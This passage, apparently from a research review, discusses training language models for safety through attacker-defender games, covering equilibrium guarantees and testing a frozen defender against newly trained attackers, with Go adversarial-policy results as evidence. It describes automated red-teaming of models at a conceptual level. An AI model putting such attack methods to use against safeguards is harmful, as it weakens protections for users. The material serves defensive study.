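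*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses separate models for the attacker and defender, each with its own reward function and a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. The defender must answer harmless requests helpfully and deflect harmful ones. The two rewards need not be opposites, so the game is generally not zero-sum, and low regret for both players no longer guarantees that their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

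The zero-sum paper acknowledges that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. Researchers could estimate how far a defender is from equilibrium by freezing it and training a new attacker against it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. A low success rate for the attacker that trained alongside the defender is much weaker evidence that the defender is near equilibrium than a low success rate for a new attacker. After nine rounds of attack and defence, Tseng and colleagues' Go program could beat every earlier adversary, but a new adversary still won 81% of games against it when the program used a superhuman level of search.
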